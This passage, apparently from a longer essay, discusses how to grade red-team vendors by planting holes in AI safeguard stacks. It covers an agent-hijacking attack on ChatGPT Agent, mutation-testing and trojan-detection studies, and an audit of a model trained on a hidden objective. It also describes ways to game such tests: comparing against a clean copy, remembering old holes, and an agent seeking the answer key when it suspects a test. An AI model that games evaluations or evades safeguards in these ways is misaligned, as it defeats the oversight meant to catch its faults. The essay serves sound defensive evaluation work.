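Reviewers should also be careful about dismissing a vulnerability because another safeguard seems to block it. When CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent in 2025, it found two security vulnerabilities that it first considered unexploitable because of the product's other protections. It later combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI.

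Some security flaws may be in software that other companies also use. OpenAI told its vendors about the flaws its red-team agents found, and AISI notified GitHub before publishing its report. A contract for a red-team trial should settle who will contact vendors, how soon, and when the red team may publish its findings.

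## Does finding planted holes predict finding unknown ones?

A developer grades red teams on planted holes to learn which team will find unknown ones. No published study appears to have compared the two abilities in people who attack safety classifiers. Software engineers often judge a set of tests by how many planted bugs it catches. They have studied for decades whether this predicts how well the tests catch real bugs, and they still disagree.

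### Do planted bugs stand in for real ones?

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, collected 357 bugs that programmers had found and fixed in five open-source Java programs. For each bug, they compared a set of tests with the same set plus one test that exposed the bug. They planted about 230,000 mutants in the programs and checked whether the extra test caught any that the other tests had missed.

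For 73% of the bugs, the extra test that caught the real bug also caught new mutants. In those cases, a programmer trying to catch more mutants might well have written a test that caught the real bug too. Part of the effect came from running more code. The extra test caught new mutants 94% of the time when it ran code that no other test had run, compared with 59% when it didn't. Similarly, a red team that tries more subjects and more kinds of input will tend to find more holes of every sort.

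Just and colleagues examined the other 95 bugs by hand. Better methods of making mutants would have covered 32 of them. For the remaining 63, or about 17% of all the bugs, they could not think of a suitable mutant. More than half of these came from faulty algorithms that the programmer had to modify or replace.

Safeguard stacks can have design faults, such as the weakness to disguised answers in Anthropic's older pair of classifiers. Raising a threshold or deleting a category would not recreate that weakness. A red team could find every hole planted in those ways and never question how the layers fit together. To test for design faults, a tester would have to include an older version of the stack.

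Software engineers dispute a second result from Just and colleagues, who generated about 35,000 sets of tests automatically and found that sets which caught more mutants were generally more likely to catch the real bug. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, objected that a larger set of tests catches more mutants and more real bugs. They analysed 231 real bugs in Java programs and 68 in C programs, drawing 10,000 random sets of tests at each of many sizes. When the sizes varied, the correlation between catching mutants and catching the real bug was mostly between 0.35 and 0.75. Among sets of the same size, it fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20.

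A correlation that low would make planted bugs almost useless for ranking testers of similar diligence. But Papadakis and colleagues also found that the top tenth of test sets by mutant score did better than random sets of the same size. The average improvement in catching the real bug was 11% for Java and 46% for C, apparently counting only bugs with a statistically significant improvement. There was no significant improvement for 40% of the Java bugs and 13% of the C bugs.

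They found a likely reason for the weak correlations. Most real bugs had at least one mutant that behaved very much like them, but fewer than 1% of the mutants closely resembled a real bug. The rest added noise to the score. A tester who plants 50 holes would have the same problem if only two or three resembled anything in a real stack.

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) replied in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* that researchers shouldn't hold the number of tests fixed in this way. Catching more mutants normally takes more tests, and they consider it unrealistic to compare random sets of equal size. The reply is partly a defence of Just's own work, since he is one of the paper's authors.

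For red teams, more effort is the equivalent of a larger set of tests. If two vendors charge the same fee and one tries twice as many ideas, the buyer should credit that vendor for the extra work, so Chen and colleagues' position suits a hiring decision. But Papadakis and colleagues' warning applies if the vendor works that hard only during the trial. A tester should record the hours and number of attempts, and report the scores both with and without adjusting for them.

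None of these correlations applies directly to human red teams, because a red team changes its approach after each refusal, while a set of software tests does the same thing every time.

It is also unclear whether planted flaws are easier to find than real ones, as the earlier estimates of remaining holes assumed they might be. In *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) found that automatically generated mutants were similar to real bugs, but that bugs planted by hand seemed harder to detect. This evidence is weak, because only one of their programs had real bugs, and it had 38. Still, someone who plants holes by hand may be tempted to make them clever, and the resulting target would reward puzzle-solving more than thoroughness.

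### Planted flaws in AI models

The nearest precedent in AI comes from interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in an image classifier. A trojan is a flaw that makes the model give a wrong answer when a particular trigger appears. With one of them, the model tended to label pictures containing a fork as a cicada.

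To grade nine tools that generate or select images to show what a model responds to, the researchers divided 1,000 people into ten groups. Each group saw the images from one tool, or from all nine together, and tried to pick each trigger from eight options. Guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time. People averaged no more than 50% correct with any single tool.

The results depended heavily on the kind of trojan. Some triggers were small patches pasted into a picture, some were everyday objects, and some were visual styles, such as a jellybean texture applied to the whole picture. None of the tools worked for styles, so they would have looked much better on a benchmark that left styles out. Red-team scores probably depend on the choice of planted holes in the same way, which is another reason to report a separate score for each kind.

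Casper and colleagues warn that finding trojans may be much easier than finding real bugs, because a model usually learns a strong link between the trigger and the wrong answer. They recommend the benchmark as one source of evidence about a tool, but not as a sufficient measure of its value.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up contest in which entrants had to find four secret trojans by any method. Two of the five entries found all four, two found three, and one found one. Both entries that found all four compared the flawed model with a clean one. One of them listed concepts that affected the flawed model's answers but not the clean model's.

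Comparing against a clean copy is a clever way to find a planted flaw, but no clean copy exists for an unknown weakness in a developer's newest product. A red team could use the same shortcut on a weakened target by sending each request to both the target and the public product and looking for differences. It would find the planted holes quickly but miss every hole the two share, and those are the ones the developer most needs to know about.

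Other contests have graded software that looks for trojans. Entrants in the early rounds of TrojAI, a research programme, mainly had to detect whether a model contained one (*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, 2026). *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) lists further contests, including one in 2022 with separate tracks for planting, detecting and analysing trojans, and one in 2025 in which entrants had to reconstruct triggers hidden in forecasting models.

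An experiment at Anthropic came closer to grading people. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a language model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded. The fourth had less access than the others and could only send the model requests, so the result is weak evidence of which team was most skilled. The researchers also didn't test whether the successful teams were better at finding problems that nobody had planted.

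### Do teams try harder when they know it's a test?

Laboratories face this question whenever an outside body checks their accuracy. In a declared proficiency test, the laboratory knows that a sample comes from an examiner, while in a blind test the examiner disguises the sample as ordinary work.

Hansen, Caudill and Boone (1985), in *Crisis in Drug Testing*, reported a blind test of 13 American laboratories that served drug-treatment clinics. The clinics submitted the test samples as if they were patients' urine. The laboratories' error rates on samples containing cocaine ranged from 0% to 100%. The researchers concluded that laboratories took more care with samples they knew were part of an evaluation. The evidence is old and concerns routine chemistry, but a red-team vendor has the same incentive and might assign its best people to a trial that could win a contract, then leave the contracted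 work to its newest recruits.

A declared trial therefore measures what a vendor can do at its best, and a good score doesn't show that the vendor will make the same effort later. A poor score is still informative, because a team that misses obvious holes while trying to impress a customer is unlikely to find them on an ordinary job.

To measure a red team's ordinary effort, the developer could plant holes in a target during a normal paid engagement. The Houston Forensic Science Center does something similar by mixing mock cases into its analysts' regular work. Its staff know the programme exists but not which cases are tests.

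However, the safest red-team trial would use a harmless subject, such as cheese recipes, and no vendor would believe that the developer wanted to restrict it. A blind trial needs a subject that the product actually restricts, so the developer should choose one where a leaked answer would do little harm. The developer should also give vendors the same kind of separate endpoint in every engagement, so that the address doesn't reveal the test.

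Blind trials are too slow for ranking vendors. If a developer hires a vendor four times a year and plants ten holes in one of those jobs each year, collecting 50 results takes five years. Secretly planting a few holes is more useful for checking a vendor that has already done well in a declared trial. If the vendor found 70% of the holes in the trial but only one of ten on an ordinary job, the developer should ask whether the same people did both jobs.

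### Searching for something rare

A competent team will regularly find holes in a target that has ten of them, but it might work for weeks on a well-defended product without finding any. Red teamers found only one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's production system, for example.

People search differently when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and about 30% when one picture in a hundred did. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) traced the effect to a change in people's willingness to report a target, rather than in their ability to see it. Frequent targets can therefore also lead to more false alarms.

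Airports use planted images partly to counter this problem. A system called threat image projection adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener flags the weapon, the system shows that it was fictional. Otherwise, it records a miss. Screeners therefore see threats more often than passengers carry them. Wolfe and colleagues' 2007 experiments give this approach some support, because short sessions with frequent targets and full feedback helped people stay willing to report targets when they later became rare.

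The comparison with red teams is loose, because a screener has a few seconds to judge a faint shape, while a red teamer may spend days on one attack and can usually recognise a dangerous answer. Rarity seems more likely to affect how soon a red teamer abandons an idea, or whether anyone follows up an odd reply that reveals only part of an answer, though nobody appears to have measured this.

If every team became less thorough by the same proportion, the ranking from a planted trial would still be right. A team that found 70% of the planted holes might find 50% of the holes in the real product, and one that found 40% might find 29%. The developer would choose the right team but underestimate how many holes that team had missed. The ranking would be wrong only if some teams cope with long periods of failure better than others, which is plausible.

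A tester can look for that difference by including long engagements with only one planted hole, or none. The developer would have to pay for weeks of work that yield very little data, so this makes sense only for the few vendors it is seriously considering.

### How could a vendor game the test?

A planted hole may be so regular that it looks planted. If a classifier blocks every question about cheddar but answers every question about Stilton, an experienced red teamer will suspect that somebody has deleted a category. The team can then stop attacking the classifiers and go through the list of subjects looking for other deletions. The tester can make this shortcut less effective by planting different kinds of holes and by leaving some requests within each hole blocked.

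Vendors can also remember holes from earlier rounds. A firm that has taken part before may keep notes, hire someone from another firm that took part, or train its automated attacker on the transcripts. The obvious defence is to change the holes every round, though the tester then has to check each new one. Reusing a few old holes on purpose helps detect vendors that remember them. Suppose a target has four old holes and six new ones, and a vendor finds all four old ones but only two of the new. If the old and new holes were equally hard to find, there would be about a 7% chance that the six finds included all four old holes. That isn't enough to accuse anybody, but the same pattern over several rounds would be. The tester should leave the old holes out of the score.

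Planting new holes doesn't help if they are all of the same type. A vendor that learns that the holes are always deleted categories or exempted file formats will try those first. On a real product, that habit would probably be harmless or even useful, unless it displaced the search for weaknesses in the design. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, object more broadly to treating red teaming as a contest to capture as many flags as possible. They want teams to examine a whole organisation's assumptions, starting before anyone builds the system. A score on planted holes can't measure the ability to do that, and a vendor whose income depended on the score would have little reason to develop that ability. The developer could reduce the pressure to maximise the score by using it only to exclude weak teams and choosing among the rest on other grounds.

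Automated red teams add a difficulty because the agent may recognise a test, or wrongly believe it is in one, as Mythos 5 did. An agent that suspects a test might search harder, give up, or look for the answer key. The tester can measure the effect by running the same agent against the same holes twice, once with a target name and instructions that suggest a test and once with wording from an ordinary engagement.

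Mixing in an unmodified stack helps expose false reports, but a vendor with access to both stacks at once can compare them, as the winning trojan hunters did. The tester should give each vendor one stack at a time and close access to it before opening the next. Vendors can still use the public product as the clean copy for comparison. In a declared trial, a harmless stand-in topic such as cheese-making prevents this, because the public product doesn't restrict it. In a blind trial, the developer can look for vendor accounts that send the same requests to both systems.

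The developer also has to decide how much to tell vendors. If it says nothing, a vendor that later learns a hole was planted may feel cheated, particularly if it wrote a long report and warned its own staff about a serious flaw. If the developer identifies the test in advance, it measures only how the vendor works when it knows it is being tested. The better compromise is to state in the contract that some engagements contain planted holes, without saying which. The vendor has then agreed to the arrangement and can do well on the tests only by working properly every time.

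That clause could lead a red teamer who finds a real hole to assume it was planted and delay reporting it. The developer should pay the same for planted and real holes and set the same reporting deadline for both, so that the vendor gains nothing by guessing which is which. It should also wait until the engagement ends to reveal which holes were planted.

### A study that would settle the question

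After a workshop on AI testing, CSET (2025) wrote that it would be extremely valuable to be able to compare how well testers had red-teamed different systems. Participants reported that the field had no established best practices. A validation study could show whether planted holes allow such a comparison.

The study would first have many red teams attack the same weakened target, with equal time and access, and rank them by the share of planted holes they find. The same teams would then attack an unmodified safeguard stack none of them had seen. Reviewers who don't know the first ranking would check every report from the second stage and combine the confirmed holes into one list. Each team's second score would be the share of that list it found, with serious holes reported separately. If the two scores agree closely across teams, success at finding planted holes predicts success at finding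 real ones.

Half the teams should attack the unmodified stack first, to even out the effect of practice. The unmodified stack also needs enough holes to distinguish stronger teams from weaker ones. Anthropic's production system would be a bad choice because most teams would score zero. A new stack that hasn't been tested externally would be better, and its developer would get a list of vulnerabilities.

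The study needs more teams than most people would expect, because luck affects both scores. Suppose the teams' true detection rates average 55%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and the true correlation between skill at planted holes and skill at real ones is 0.7. Suppose also that luck accounts for half the variation in the scores on real holes. The correlation that the researchers could expect to see is

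0.7 × √(a × b)

where a is the share of the variation in planted-hole scores that reflects skill, and b is the same share for real holes. With ten planted holes, a is about 0.5. The last column below gives the number of teams needed for an 80% chance of detecting the correlation at the usual 0.05 standard.

| Planted holes per team | Expected correlation | Teams needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 62 |
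| 30 | 0.43 | 41 |
| 50 | 0.45 | 37 |

If luck affected neither score, 14 teams would be enough. Increasing the number of planted holes from 30 to 50 reduces the number of teams needed by only four, because by then most of the luck is in the scores on real holes. A longer second stage would therefore help more.

A developer is unlikely to hire 40 firms, but it could run the study with individual red teamers, since Anthropic's first bounty programme alone had about 183 active participants. The result would then apply to individuals, and a firm that divides work well may be better than its members' scores suggest. Automated red teams could also take part, but the researchers should analyse them separately from people.

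The study should also record predictors that are easier to collect, such as each participant's credentials, past bounty earnings and success with published jailbreaks on an older system. If past earnings predict real finds just as well, a developer has no reason to build weakened targets. Separate scores for missing subjects, exempted inputs and moved thresholds would show which kind of weakening is worth the effort. However, comparing several predictors would require more participants than the table indicates.

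Everyone who completes the first stage should go on to the second, including those who find almost nothing. Dropping them would save money but narrow the range of scores, which would probably make the correlation look weaker than it is. It would also remove the people whose results could show whether a very low score on planted holes is a good reason not to hire someone.
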